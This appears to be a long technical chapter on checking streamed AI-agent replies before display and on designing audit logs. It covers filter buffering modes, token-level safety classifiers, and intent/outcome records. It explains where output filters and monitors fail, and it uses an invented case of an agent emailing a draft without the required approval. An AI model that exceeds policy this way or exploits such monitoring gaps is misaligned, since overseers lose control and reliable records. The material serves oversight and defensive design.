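| Credential (Sovereign Execution Broker) | The exact request and the target's current state; nothing that needs no credential | Low if the target refuses everyone else, high if old passwords still work | A certificate, a series of checks and a new credential for each action | Signed records of refusals and of attempted actions, each tied to its certificate |

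## How can streamed text be checked before the user reads it?

A reply takes effect when somebody reads it, so a check can stop it only before it reaches the screen. Checks on tool calls don't cover replies, such as an answer that quotes a revenue figure the company hasn't published. Software can hold the whole answer until it passes a check, release it in checked blocks, score each token (a word or part of a word) as it arrives, or show the text immediately and retract it if it fails the check.

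### How long the user waits

If the software holds back *n* tokens at a time, the model generates *v* tokens per second, and each check takes *c* seconds, the user sees the first text after *n*/*v* + *c* seconds. At 80 tokens per second, the wait is 2.5 seconds for a 200-token block or 15 seconds for a whole 1,200-token answer, plus the checking time in each case. The table uses these figures.

| Design | Wait for the first text | What the user may have read when the check rejects something | What the log should then hold |
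|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer | 15 seconds plus the check | None of the answer | The rejected answer, marked as withheld, and what the user received instead |
| Release 200-token blocks | 2.5 seconds plus the check | Every earlier block, up to 1,000 tokens | The released text, the rejected block and the point where release stopped |
| Score each token | About 0.01 seconds plus the check | Everything before the token that triggered the stop | The released text, the withheld token, and the score and threshold behind the stop |
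| Show at once, retract later | About 0.01 seconds | Everything sent before the stop, including the rejected text | The text as shown, the times of display and retraction, and whether the client removed it |

With block release, the model can generate the second block while the check runs on the first, so the user doesn't wait an extra 2.5 seconds for every block. If checking a block is faster than generating it, the complete answer arrives only one check later than it would without checking. The main benefit over holding the whole answer is that the user can start reading after 2.5 seconds instead of 15. Most people read far more slowly than 80 tokens per second, so they may not notice any further delay.

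### Holding the whole answer

OpenClaw holds back both previews and finished blocks of an answer while a plugin at `before_agent_finalize` reviews it, so the user has read none of the answer when the plugin decides.

The hook can request another answer but can't block one. According to the May 2026 edition of OpenClaw's hook guide, a plugin can return `revise` with an instruction for the model and cap the number of extra passes. After those passes, OpenClaw continues with the model's natural answer, even if it still contains the revenue figure. If a plugin exceeds its time limit, OpenClaw aborts it and moves on to the next one, so a slow check probably lets the answer through as well. An operator who needs to block an answer should add a plugin at `message_sending`, which can cancel delivery.

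Deferral also doesn't cover commentary, which OpenClaw still shows live, so a figure in an interim message could reach the user unchecked. But live commentary can also help the user. In the quarterly report example, the sentence "I'll attach the draft" gave the user a few seconds to press stop before the email went out. The user still gets that warning if the provider labels the sentence as commentary. If the provider doesn't label it, OpenClaw apparently defers it with the rest of the text and then replaces it with the final answer. Because deferral doesn't delay tool calls, the email would then go out without the warning, and the check would have removed the user's only chance to intervene.

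### Releasing checked blocks

By default, two large cloud services check streamed text in chunks before releasing it. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, the Azure OpenAI service buffers the model's output, runs its content filters on the buffer, and either returns the text or blocks it with an error. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes the same method, called synchronous mode, in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails.

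NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source toolkit, can also withhold rejected text, but only if the operator sets `stream_first` to false. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* gives a default block size of 200 tokens, and each check also includes the last 50 tokens of the previous block. By default, the user receives each block before it is checked. NVIDIA's diagrams show the buffer filling in both modes, so showing the text first apparently saves only the checking time, not the 2.5 seconds spent filling the buffer.

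Smaller blocks reduce the wait but require more checks. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, for a gateway between applications and model providers, gives the example of a 50-token buffer. A 1,200-token answer would then need 24 checks instead of six, and each check would be based on less text. Kong's policy also inspects only the user's input by default, so replies aren't checked unless the operator changes `guarding_mode`.

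On Telegram, OpenClaw automatically switches to block release when a plugin that modifies replies prevents previews. It then sends completed blocks through normal delivery, where hooks can process each one first. This applies to ordinary turns with one agent, unless the operator has explicitly disabled block streaming. It doesn't apply to group threads configured for several agents.

OpenClaw's blocks can also be larger than NeMo's. On Discord, Signal and Slack, OpenClaw by default merges finished pieces until it has 1,500 characters or the model has been idle for a second. At 80 tokens per second and roughly four characters per token, generating 1,500 characters takes about 4.7 seconds.

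Blocks can be as short as a sentence. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that holds back each sentence while a small language model checks it and the main model writes the next one. They estimated the delay by replaying answers that averaged 160 tokens in 16 pieces. Each check took 36 milliseconds, so pausing the main model for all 16 would add 576 milliseconds to the answer. Running the checks while the main model writes adds only 36 milliseconds at speeds up to 160 tokens per second, because each check finishes before the next sentence does. At 320 tokens per second, the main model writes sentences faster than the small model can check them, and the added delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds.

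### Why a harmless beginning can hide a harmful whole

*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an answer that first explains that poaching is illegal and damages local communities, then continues with "However" and a step-by-step guide for people determined to do it anyway. A check on the opening alone would correctly pass it, because the opening is harmless by itself. A later check can still stop the guide if it runs before the guide reaches the user.

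A check that releases an answer sentence by sentence can miss a leak that only later text reveals. Suppose the first sentence is "Revenue was 4.2 million" and the fifth is "These figures come from the unpublished draft." The first sentence leaks the figure, but an answer based on a published report could begin with the same sentence. The check must therefore either hold back both answers or release both. To tell them apart, a check needs to hold the whole answer before releasing any of it, or have outside information about where the figure came from.

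A check can also miss harm if it receives too little of the earlier text. With NeMo's default settings, a check on the third block receives only 50 earlier tokens, although the user has read 400, so it can't detect harm that depends on something in the first block.

Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, shows that no fixed overlap is long enough even for some simple text patterns. For example, a rule may look for one word, then any amount of text on the same line, then a second word. The gap between the two words can be longer than any fixed overlap. Frost instead keeps the pattern matcher's progress between chunks, rather than a copy of recent text. The monitor updates that progress with each new chunk before deciding whether to release it, so it withholds the chunk that completes a forbidden combination, but it has already released the earlier chunks.

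A check can also go wrong at the end of a chunk. A rule against the whole word "shape" matches when the text so far ends in "shape", but the next letter might be an "s". Frost's monitor uses only the text received so far, so it blocks the chunk, as would a rescan of the whole text at that point. In more than 200,000 test cases, the monitor always made the same decision as a full rescan. For 16,384 characters in 64-character chunks, it took a median of 30.2 milliseconds in total, compared with 96.6 for rescanning, but rescanning was faster with 512-character chunks. Frost doesn't claim that the rules are complete, and a rule that looks for "4.2 million" would still miss "just over four million".

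### Classifiers that judge partial answers

Pattern rules can't account for meaning, so several research groups have trained classifiers that work on unfinished text. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one that checks the user's prompt and then labels each token of the answer as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial. The surrounding software controls whether the answer is interrupted.

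A classifier trained on complete answers does badly at checking text as it streams. Li and colleagues assembled 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers with a label for each word, and trained a classifier to score answers token by token. For comparison, they trained a classifier of the same size (7 billion parameters) on complete answers and ran it on partial ones. It wrongly stopped about 37% of harmless answers, while the token-by-token classifier wrongly stopped 2.3%. The token-by-token classifier also caught 97.2% of harmful answers, after an average of 18% of their tokens. The harmful answers in the collection average about 416 words, so a user who receives every token immediately might have read roughly 75 words before the stop.

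An operator can reduce false alarms by stopping an answer only after *k* harmful tokens, but will then miss more harmful answers. As Li and colleagues raised *k* towards 10, the share of stops that were correct rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful answers caught fell from about 99% to 91%. A higher *k* also lets the user read more harmful words before the stop.

SentGuard judges whole sentences instead. Across five benchmarks, it flagged 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones at some point. The token-level version of Qwen3Guard flagged an average of 69.6% of unsafe answers and 9.3% of safe ones in the same tests. Based on Yu and colleagues' figures, SentGuard flagged about 80% of unsafe answers in the first sentence, before the user would have read anything, and about another 10% in the second.

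These results probably overstate how well either classifier would do with the revenue figure. The classifiers receive the user's request as well as the answer, and in Li and colleagues' collection, all but 160 of the 12,837 harmful answers follow a harmful prompt. "How did the quarter go?" contains no such clue. The labels are also approximate, because Li and colleagues had a language model pick out harmful sentences and then marked every noun, verb and adjective in them as harmful.

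As with tool calls, false alarms can far outnumber correct ones when harm is rare. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, a checker with a 2.3% false-alarm rate would wrongly stop about 23 harmless answers for each harmful one, and SentGuard, at 7.41%, would wrongly stop about 74.

*PGuard* (2026) reads the main model's internal state, so the computation that predicts the next token also scores the risk of the current one. To reduce wrong stops, an operator can send only flagged text to a slower model that reasons about it before deciding whether to stop the answer. The user will presumably have to wait for that decision, but most answers never need one.

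A separate classifier's speed limits how often it can run. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) divides the time the classifier needs per decision by the time the main model needs per token. If the ratio is below 1, the decision arrives before the next token is ready. If it is above 1, visible text slows to the classifier's pace. At 80 tokens per second, each token takes 12.5 milliseconds, so a 36-millisecond check on every token would cut the visible speed to about 28 tokens per second. A 1,200-token answer would then take 43 seconds instead of 15.

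### Showing text first and retracting it later

Azure's alternative to buffering, the Asynchronous Filter, sends each token immediately and runs the filters in the background. Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, which is around 250 tokens, or three seconds at 80 tokens per second. In Microsoft's sample of a blocked stream, the user asks for song lyrics, and the filter stops the answer after about 990 characters have been sent.

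Microsoft (2023) at first required customers to apply for approval to use the feature, because harmful text could reach users before the signal did. Customers with permission to change filtering policies can now turn the feature on themselves. Microsoft recommends it for uses such as internal development tools, and advises developers to remove rejected text from the screen when the signal arrives.

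Azure's `check_offset` field shows how far the filters have got. A client could hide everything beyond that point, but this would bring back the buffering that the mode is meant to avoid. The field is more useful in a log, where it shows how much text had passed the filters when the user pressed stop or the connection broke. It counts characters from the start of the prompt, so an auditor has to subtract the prompt's length to find the corresponding position in the answer.

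Bedrock also has an asynchronous mode, which blocks later chunks once it finds a problem but can't mask sensitive information. An operator who relies on Bedrock to replace account numbers with a placeholder would lose that protection by switching to this mode to speed up the chat. AWS warns about this in its documentation, but a developer can switch modes by changing a single word in a request.

When NeMo rejects a block in its default mode, it ends the stream with an error object. NVIDIA notes that the user has already received the tokens up to that point, so the developer's program must remove them. If the program ignores the error, the rejected text stays on the screen, and the user may mistake a partial answer for a complete one.

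If the user has already read text in a chat, deleting it doesn't undo that. The user may also have copied the revenue figure, or a phone may have shown it in a notification. The server can log that it requested the deletion, but only the client can confirm that the text disappeared.

### Filters in the client

A developer can also filter text in the chat window. IBM's *Customize message flow* covers the chat that companies embed in their web pages for agents built on watsonx Orchestrate. The event `pre:stream:delta` runs before the chat processes each streamed piece, and `pre:receive` runs before it receives the complete reply. IBM's sample code replaces the word "confidential" with "[REDACTED]" in each piece. If the stream splits the word into "confi" and "dential", neither piece matches and the user reads the whole word. A developer can avoid this by suppressing the pieces and changing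 the complete reply instead, but the user then has to wait for the complete reply.

A filter in the client protects only that client, so a user who sends the same question from another program receives the original answer. Even in the filtered chat, the original text reaches the user's browser, where anyone who can inspect network traffic can read it. The stored message also keeps the original wording unless the developer's code sets `saveUpdate`, and IBM warns that changes made at `pre:receive` might not run in every session.

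A filter on the server covers every client that connects to it. LiveKit's *LLM Output Replacement*, a recipe for voice agents, removes the model's tagged reasoning before the software turns the answer into speech. It holds back the last few characters whenever they could be the start of a tag, so it catches tags split across two chunks of the stream. This matters more for speech than for text because a client can't erase a sentence the user has heard. The chat history also gets the filtered text, so an operator who may need the removed reasoning later has to log the model's output before the filter runs.

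## What should an audit record contain?

An audit record should let an auditor answer five questions about an action: what happened, in what context, whether policy allowed it, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Nian and colleagues turn these questions into five dimensions of auditability, one for each part of their verdict tuple. The table applies them to the version of the quarterly report example in which the agent emails the draft to the finance chief.

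| Question | Dimension | What the record needs |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Action recoverability | The email call, with its recipient, attachment and result |
| In what context? | Lifecycle coverage | The request, the file search, and any blocked attempts, retries and approvals |
| Did policy allow it? | Policy checkability | Whether the file was a draft and whether anyone approved the email |
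| Who was responsible? | Responsibility attribution | The chain from the user through the agent to the email tool |
| Is the evidence trustworthy? | Evidence integrity | Protection against later changes |

A log with an entry for every action can still be of little use. In one of Nian and colleagues' examples, a log has an entry for a database call but omits the query and the data returned, so an auditor can't reconstruct the call.

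### How one missing field can make a policy undecidable

An audit can end without a verdict because the record is insufficient to decide whether an action complied with a policy. A policy is undecidable if some field it requires is missing from the records of every step that could help to decide it (Nian and colleagues, Proposition 1).

Suppose the policy is "An email may carry a draft only if a person has approved that email." Here are two versions of the record:

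| Field | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 09:14:09 | 09:14:09 |
| Tool | `send_email` | `send_email` |
| Recipient | Finance chief | Finance chief |
| File | `/finance/q3/report.pdf` | `/finance/q3/report.pdf` |
| Result | Accepted by the mail server | Accepted by the mail server |
| Document status | No such field | Draft |
| Approval | No such field | Not requested |

Record A would be the same whether the user approved the draft before the agent sent it or was never asked. Any method that uses only Record A must therefore give the same verdict in both cases, and because only the first case complies, the method must be wrong in at least one of them. Adding the document status wouldn't help, because it would also be the same in both cases. Record B has an approval field, which would differ between the two cases, and it shows a violation.

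Nian and colleagues' own proof is shorter because they define a policy as decidable only if the record has every required field. They admit the result isn't deep, but it matters in practice because the same omission affects every policy that requires approval, including those for payments and deletions.

The definition is slightly too strict. If Record A showed that the attachment was the final version, the email would comply whether or not anyone had approved it, but the policy would still be undecidable under the definition. Having every field also doesn't guarantee a verdict, because an approval that doesn't identify a particular email could belong to a different one.

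The value "not requested" in Record B is also important because an empty field could mean either that nobody asked for approval or that the harness doesn't log approvals. Nian and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity for whole phases of a run and suggest that a harness may need to mark explicitly when each phase begins and ends.

Missing fields are hard to fill in later. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text so an auditor can work out which of several agents wrote a passage. When they removed all agent identifiers, the method still attributed 21.5% to 24.5% of the output at the agent level, compared with at most 4.2% for the baselines. This may help assign responsibility when logs are missing, but no analysis of the text could establish whether the user clicked "approve".

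### Write the intent before the action and the outcome after it

tianpan.co's *The Audit Trail Mismatch*, a blog post about joining agent logs, recommends writing the audit record once, when the action completes. But if the harness crashes after sending the email and before saving the record, the audit log has no trace of the email. It is safer to write two entries:

1. The enforcement point saves an *intent* entry with the tool call, its arguments and the policy decision.
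2. If the decision is to allow the call, the harness runs the tool.
3. The harness saves an *outcome* entry with the result and the identifier of the intent entry.

The combination of entries then gives the auditor information that a single entry couldn't:

| Intent entry | Outcome entry | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Present | The tool ran and returned this result |
| Allowed | Missing | The email may or may not have gone out, so the auditor has to check the mail server |
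| Denied | Missing | The check refused the call, and there is no sign that it ran |
| Denied | Present | The tool ran despite the refusal |
| Missing | Present | The call avoided the check, or the log lost an entry |

This works only if the harness finishes saving the intent entry before it runs the tool. Azure SRE Agent has roughly the right structure. According to Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions*, it logs a `ToolStart` and a `ToolEnd` event with the same `CallId` for each call. Microsoft doesn't specify whether the agent waits for the start event to reach storage. An operator who wants that guarantee also has to decide whether to run or block the tool call when storage is unavailable.

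*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format in which every record has a `record_phase` field set to `pre_execution`, `post_execution` or `concurrent`. Records of refused decisions must be `pre_execution`. For systems that the EU classifies as high-risk, the format requires a `pre_execution` record before the agent changes anything in an outside system, moves money or delegates to another agent.

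To establish that a refusal worked, an auditor needs both a record of the denial and evidence that the effect didn't occur. Sharif argues that a record written before the action proves that the policy was enforced, but an observer, such as a plugin at Hermes's `pre_command` hook, could save "denied" just before Hermes runs the command anyway.

The label can also be wrong. In Sharif's example, a record marked `pre_execution` gives the call's duration as 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known before the call finished. The word "success" is ambiguous as well. In a `pre_execution` record it means the agent had permission to proceed, and in a `post_execution` record it means the action worked. Someone who counts successful payments without checking the phase could count each payment twice.

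The second entry adds little time. Sharif estimates that hashing and signing a record takes about 2 milliseconds, so two entries would take about 4. A timestamp from an outside service would be better evidence of when a record existed, but it takes another 50 to 200 milliseconds.

### The fields

The table lists the fields that an agent's audit record needs.

| Field | What an auditor can't establish without it |
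|---|---|
| Identifiers for the request, the call and the entry | Which entries belong together |
| Time and phase | Whether the decision came before the action |
| Actor and delegation chain | On whose authority the agent acted |
| Interface path | Which hooks and checks should have run |
| Tool and arguments | What the agent tried to do |
| Policy version and decision | Which rule applied at the time, and what the check decided |
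| Approval | Who approved what, or whether anyone was asked |
| Result | Whether the action took effect |
| Generated text | What the model produced, including interim messages |
| Delivered text | What the harness left in the channel |
| Displayed text | What the user could have read, and when |

The *delegation chain* should start with a person or a scheduled job, not with the agent. Surapani and colleagues divide the parties into five layers: the human user, the operator, the main agent, its sub-agents and the tool's endpoint. A mail server often records only the sending account, so if every user's email goes out from the agent's account, the server's log can't show who asked for it. The chain can branch, for example when the main agent gives the file search to one sub-agent and the directory lookup to another.

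Surapani and colleagues distinguish this chain of authority from the route information took to reach the agent. An audit record should include both. If the finance chief's address came from the staff directory, the user probably wanted the agent to email it. If the address came from a web page the agent read, the email could be the result of an attack, even though the delegation chain is the same.

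The *policy version* is easy to overlook. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) points out that a trace can include every tool call without the version of the policy that allowed it. If the company tightens its rule on drafts in November, an auditor who tests an October email against the current rule may find a violation where there was none. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed monitoring traces, but only six clearly showed where a person or policy could stop an action. These counts don't measure how common such controls are, because Shi and DiFranzo selected documents with a lot of technical detail, and a control may exist without being publicly documented.

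An audit record needs separate fields for generated, delivered and displayed text because they can differ. The harness usually can't confirm what appeared on the screen, so the field for displayed text should also include the evidence for it, such as "updates sent" or "confirmed by the client".

### Joining the logs with one identifier

The information for these fields usually starts out in several logs. In an illustrative example from tianpan.co, a user asks an agent to send a report to the CFO. The chat app, the agent, the tool and the mail provider each log part of what happens, and each log uses a different kind of identifier. To connect the logs, an engineer has to match users and approximate times, even though the clocks can differ by several hundred milliseconds.

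Suppose a scheduled job emails a cash summary to the finance chief 0.4 seconds after the quarterly report goes out, and the mail provider's clock is 0.4 seconds slow:

| Log | What it has | Identifier | Time on its own clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | The request and the confirmation | Turn 118 | 09:14:00.0 and 09:14:12.0 |
| Agent | The email call for the report, with the address and file path | Run 5521 | 09:14:09.1 |
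| Email tool | The request to the mail provider and its status | Request 90 | 09:14:09.1 |
| Mail provider | The report email: recipient, attachment fingerprint, time | Message 441 | 09:14:08.7 |
| Mail provider | The cash summary email: recipient, attachment fingerprint, time | Message 442 | 09:14:09.1 |

Both emails have the same recipient, and the time of message 442, the cash summary, exactly matches the time in the agent's log. An auditor who picks the email closest in time would therefore choose the cash summary, compare its fingerprint with the draft's, and wrongly conclude that the draft never left the company.

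A single identifier, created when the request arrives, avoids this:

1. The chat gateway creates a transaction identifier, `tx-7c1e`, for the user's request. For a scheduled job, the scheduler creates it.
2. The harness adds the identifier to every model call, tool call and sub-agent. It does this itself, because a model could copy the identifier incorrectly.
3. The email tool saves the identifier in its own log and, if the mail provider accepts extra fields, sends it along with the message.
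4. If the provider doesn't accept it, the tool saves the provider's message number, 441, next to `tx-7c1e`.

The auditor can now go from the chat to message 441 without comparing times. One request can lead to several tool calls, so each call also needs its own identifier. Azure SRE Agent has a `TraceId` for the whole request and a `CallId` for each tool call. The fields Microsoft lists for all events identify the agent and the conversation but not the user, so an auditor would need another source for the user's name.

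### A record of the quarterly report

The record below is invented, and its field names don't follow any standard. It has entries for the intent, the outcome and the text of the turn. The company's policy still requires approval for a draft, but the automatic check only looks for the word "draft" in the file name.

```json
[
  {
    "record_id": "rec-0412",
    "transaction_id": "tx-7c1e",
    "call_id": "call-31",
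    "phase": "intent",
    "time": "2026-10-05T09:14:09.100Z",
    "recorder": "tool-gateway",
    "delegation_chain": [
      "user:4821",
      "operator:finance-it",
      "agent:office-assistant",
      "tool:send_email"
    ],
    "versions": {"harness": "2.4.1", "model": "example-model-3"},
    "interface_path": {
      "request": "company-chat",
      "action": "email-tool to mail-server"
    },
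    "tool": {
      "name": "send_email",
      "arguments": {
        "to": "finance-chief@example.com",
        "subject": "Quarterly report",
        "attachment": "/finance/q3/report.pdf"
      },
      "argument_sources": {
        "to": "staff directory",
        "attachment": "file search"
      },
      "body_ref": "vault:body-2207",
      "attachment_fingerprint": "hmac-sha256:5b1f...",
      "document_status": "draft"
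    },
    "policy": {
      "id": "drafts-need-approval",
      "version": "12",
      "decision": "allow",
      "reason": "file name does not contain 'draft'"
    },
    "approval": {"status": "not_requested"},
    "prev_hash": "9e07..."
  },
  {
    "record_id": "rec-0413",
    "transaction_id": "tx-7c1e",
    "call_id": "call-31",
    "phase": "outcome",
    "intent_record_id": "rec-0412",
    "time": "2026-10-05T09:14:09.350Z",
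    "recorder": "tool-gateway",
    "result": {
      "status": "accepted_by_mail_server",
      "provider_message_id": "441"
    },
    "prev_hash": "c41a..."
  },
  {
    "record_id": "rec-0414",
    "transaction_id": "tx-7c1e",
    "phase": "reply",
    "time": "2026-10-05T09:14:12.000Z",
    "recorder": "chat-gateway",
    "generated_text": [
      "I'll look for the report.",
      "There's a draft and a final version. I'll attach the draft.",
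      "I've sent the quarterly report to the finance chief."
    ],
    "delivered_text": "I've sent the quarterly report to the finance chief.",
    "displayed_text": {
      "source": "preview updates sent; no client confirmation",
      "items": [
        {"generated_item": 0, "from": "09:14:02", "until": "09:14:05"},
        {"generated_item": 1, "from": "09:14:05", "until": "09:14:11"},
        {"generated_item": 2, "from": "09:14:11", "until": null}
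      ]
    },
    "turn_status": "completed",
    "prev_hash": "07d2..."
  }
]
```

With this record, an auditor can conclude that the email violated the policy, because the file was a draft and nobody requested approval. The check allowed it because its rule looked only at the file name, while the recorder got the document's status from the company's document system. Responsibility therefore probably extends to whoever wrote the rule. The user also had some warning, since the chat gateway sent the sentence about the draft about four seconds before the email left. (The `prev_hash` fields help to detect later changes.)

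The result is "accepted by mail server", not "delivered" or "read", because that is all the email tool can establish.

### How much of the payload to keep

The payload is usually the most useful part of a record and the most sensitive. An operator can keep it in four ways:

| Choice | What an auditor can do | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full text in the log | Read exactly what the agent sent or received | High: anyone with access to the log can read it, including any passwords or personal data |
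| Hash | Confirm that a file or text they already have is the same one | Low, but someone may be able to guess short values |
| Reference to a protected store | Read the full text if they have permission and the store still has it | Medium: the text still exists, but with its own access rules and deletion date |
| Selected fields | Decide the policies that depend on those fields | Depends on the fields, and recipients and file names can be sensitive too |

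A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from data. The same data always produces the same hash, and nobody can recover the data from the hash. An auditor who has both versions of the quarterly report can hash each one to find out which went to the finance chief, but would learn almost nothing from the hash with neither file.

An attacker can recover a short or predictable value from its hash by hashing likely values until one matches. At a billion guesses per second, a computer can try all 10 billion possible ten-digit phone numbers in ten seconds. The fingerprint in the example record prevents this by including a secret key in the calculation (the `hmac` in its name), so people without the key can't test their guesses.

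Sharif's format forbids raw inputs and outputs in the audit record and stores a single hash of all the arguments to a tool. To confirm a draft's recipient, an auditor would have to reproduce the subject, the file path and every other argument exactly. Under Proposition 1, a rule such as "no drafts to outside addresses" is undecidable from these records alone. Sharif allows operators to keep the raw data in a separate system and link it through the record's identifier, and most would probably need to.

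For most agents, a mixture is probably best, as in the example record. The log holds the few fields the policies need, a keyed hash identifies the attachment, and a protected store holds the body of the email. The operator can then delete the email's text after a few months and keep the log for years. Nian and colleagues list redaction, selective recording and access controls as ways to reconcile auditing with privacy law, but they haven't established which would keep enough detail for an audit.

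Different people also need different parts of the record. Shi and DiFranzo recommend separate views for developers, operators, auditors, users and affected third parties, all linked to the same action identifier. A customer whose data was in the draft might need to know what the agent sent, who authorized it, which company is responsible and how to request a correction, but doesn't need the rest of the conversation.

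### The IETF draft and the OpenTelemetry conventions

Sharif's format is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit one. This draft has a single author, dates from 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027. Its header says "Standards Track" because the author hopes it will become a standard, but it is still a proposal, so following it does not make a product compliant with an IETF audit standard.

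OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for telemetry, so that tools from different companies can process the same data. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines names for the data an agent produces, such as `gen_ai.conversation.id`. A *span* is one timed operation, such as a call to an agent, and a *trace* connects the spans of a request. The conventions are unfinished, with the status "Development". According to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, they now have their own repository, so the details below may have changed.

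| | Agent Audit Trail draft | OpenTelemetry agent conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Evidence for audits | Monitoring and debugging |
| Message text | Hashes only | Off by default; tools may filter or shorten it |
| User who made the request | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |
| Policy and approval | Decisions, reasons for refusal, human overrides | No fields |
| Intent and outcome | Separate records for some actions | One span with a start and an end |
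| Text on the user's screen | No dedicated record | No field; records the model's output |
| Protection against changes | Hash chain and optional signatures | No fields |

Neither format would be enough for the quarterly report, because both lack a dedicated field for the user and a way to record displayed text. An operator would have to add them. The single span is also a weakness, because tracing software normally exports a span only after it has ended. If the harness crashed just after an email went out, there might be no span for that email.

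OpenTelemetry is still a practical starting point because many tools support it and its trace identifiers can connect the logs. It leaves out messages by default, which is sensible for telemetry, and the conventions warn that message text is likely to contain personal data. For operators who need the text for an audit, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines an optional event that can store inputs and outputs separately from the trace. Audit records should go through a channel that doesn't sample, and each record should include the trace identifier.

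### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs only for *high-risk* systems, which include many of those that companies use in hiring or to assess people's credit. An agent that emails quarterly reports almost certainly isn't one, but an agent that ranks job applicants could be. Three articles deal with logs:

- Article 12 requires that a high-risk system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after the system is on the market and in use.
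- Article 19 requires the *provider*, which develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market, to keep the automatic logs that are under its control. The period must suit the system's purpose and be at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.
- Article 26 imposes the same minimum on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, for logs under its control. It also requires the deployer to monitor how the system operates.

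These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the start dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The 2027 date is for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and the 2028 date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

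The EU AI Act doesn't specify which fields the logs of most high-risk systems must contain. Article 12 lists required fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The operator of a hiring agent therefore has to work out which events matter and whether to keep full prompts or only previews.

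The Article 12 checklist in Sharif's draft is unreliable. The draft gives August 2026 as the start date, although the postponement had taken effect three weeks before the draft was published. It also attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12 instead of Articles 19 and 26, and its checklist presents the biometric requirements as if they applied to every high-risk system.

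## How can a log show what is missing or altered?

An entry can be absent from an audit log for several reasons, and each supports a different conclusion. Suppose an auditor finds no record that the user approved the email with the draft. The harness may never have asked for approval, the logger may have been down when the user gave it, or someone may have deleted the entry later.

| Case | What a bare log has | What would identify the case |
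|---|---|---|
| Nothing happened | No entry | Start and end markers for the approval step, with no loss between them |
| It happened, but the harness didn't record it | No entry | A gap in the numbering, a count of dropped events, or another system's record |
| The harness recorded it and shortened it | Text that stops early | The original length and a hash |
| The harness redacted it | Missing or replaced text | A marker with a reason code |
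| Someone deleted it later | No entry | A deletion record, or a break in a hash chain |

A missing record is evidence only if the log is complete for the period in question. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, uses a teaching case in which a firm's policy requires prior approval for every external email with an attachment. One such email left the firm, but the server that issues approvals has no record of approving it. If the server's log is complete for the time when someone could have approved the email, the missing record contradicts the firm's claim that it followed the policy. The surviving records contain no approval for a second email either, but the firm lost an hour of the relevant log in a storage migration, so Zhao classes this email as undecidable.

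### Shortened and redacted text

Hermes's gateway hooks cut requests and replies to 500 characters, and Nous Research documents no marker showing that text was cut and no record of its original length. If a user's request opens with a long explanation and ends with "show me the email before you send it", the logged copy may stop before that instruction. An agent that sent the email without showing it would then appear to have done what the user asked. A logged request of exactly 500 characters may have been cut, but it could also be complete.

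When a tool returns more structured detail than OpenClaw will store, OpenClaw keeps a compact summary and sets `persistedDetailsTruncated: true`, so the auditor at least knows that something is missing. Plugins at `tool_result_persist` run before this truncation, so one could presumably save the original size and a hash. Even a size alone, like those in Hermes's `subagent_stop` event, is enough to distinguish an empty search result from a large customer list.

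A more useful marker would have the size, the hash and the reason together, as in this invented example:

```json
{
  "field": "tool_result",
  "kept": "first 500 characters",
  "original_characters": 18240,
  "original_hash": "hmac-sha256:77d0...",
  "reason": "size_limit"
}
```

The harness has to compute the length and the hash before it cuts the text. Sharif's draft format includes a `content_fingerprint` field for a hash of the full content before any redaction.

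Redactions need a reason code because a reader can't otherwise tell one made for privacy from a cover-up. When a Hermes plugin blocks a prompt at `pre_llm_call`, the harness stores a placeholder in the history sent to the model and keeps the user's words only as display metadata. An auditor can therefore read the prompt in the desktop app but not in the model's history.

When a plugin blocks a prompt, OpenClaw stores the replacement message, the plugin's identifier and the time, but not the prompt's text. It also keeps the plugin's internal reason out of transcripts and logs. This protects sensitive prompts, but the auditor can't establish whether the block was justified. OpenClaw suggests logging "a safe category" in place of the internal reason. A code such as `unpublished_financials` would identify the kind of rule without repeating the figures in the prompt.

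Such codes work best if they never change. Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance*, the documentation for a platform that runs agents, lists fixed codes for failed logins, such as `expired_token`, so that searches and alerts keep working across releases. Other failures take their reason from the text of an error message, and Solace warns that these reasons are less stable.

### Sequence numbers, drop counts and heartbeats

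If a recorder numbers its events, a jump from 41 to 44 shows that two are missing. Solace numbers every audit event with a counter that starts at 1 when the process starts. It also gives each event a random identifier for that process, because without it a restart could look like a second set of events with the same numbers.

The recorder must assign each event a sequence number before anything can discard the event. Nous Research lists no sequence number or drop count for Hermes's streaming hooks, so when a stalled observer loses its oldest fragments, the remaining ones don't show that any are missing. A plugin can detect the loss by joining the fragments it received and comparing them with the complete response text that `on_stream_end` passes. Hermes keeps a separate queue for each callback, so a stall in the fragment logger doesn't discard the end event.

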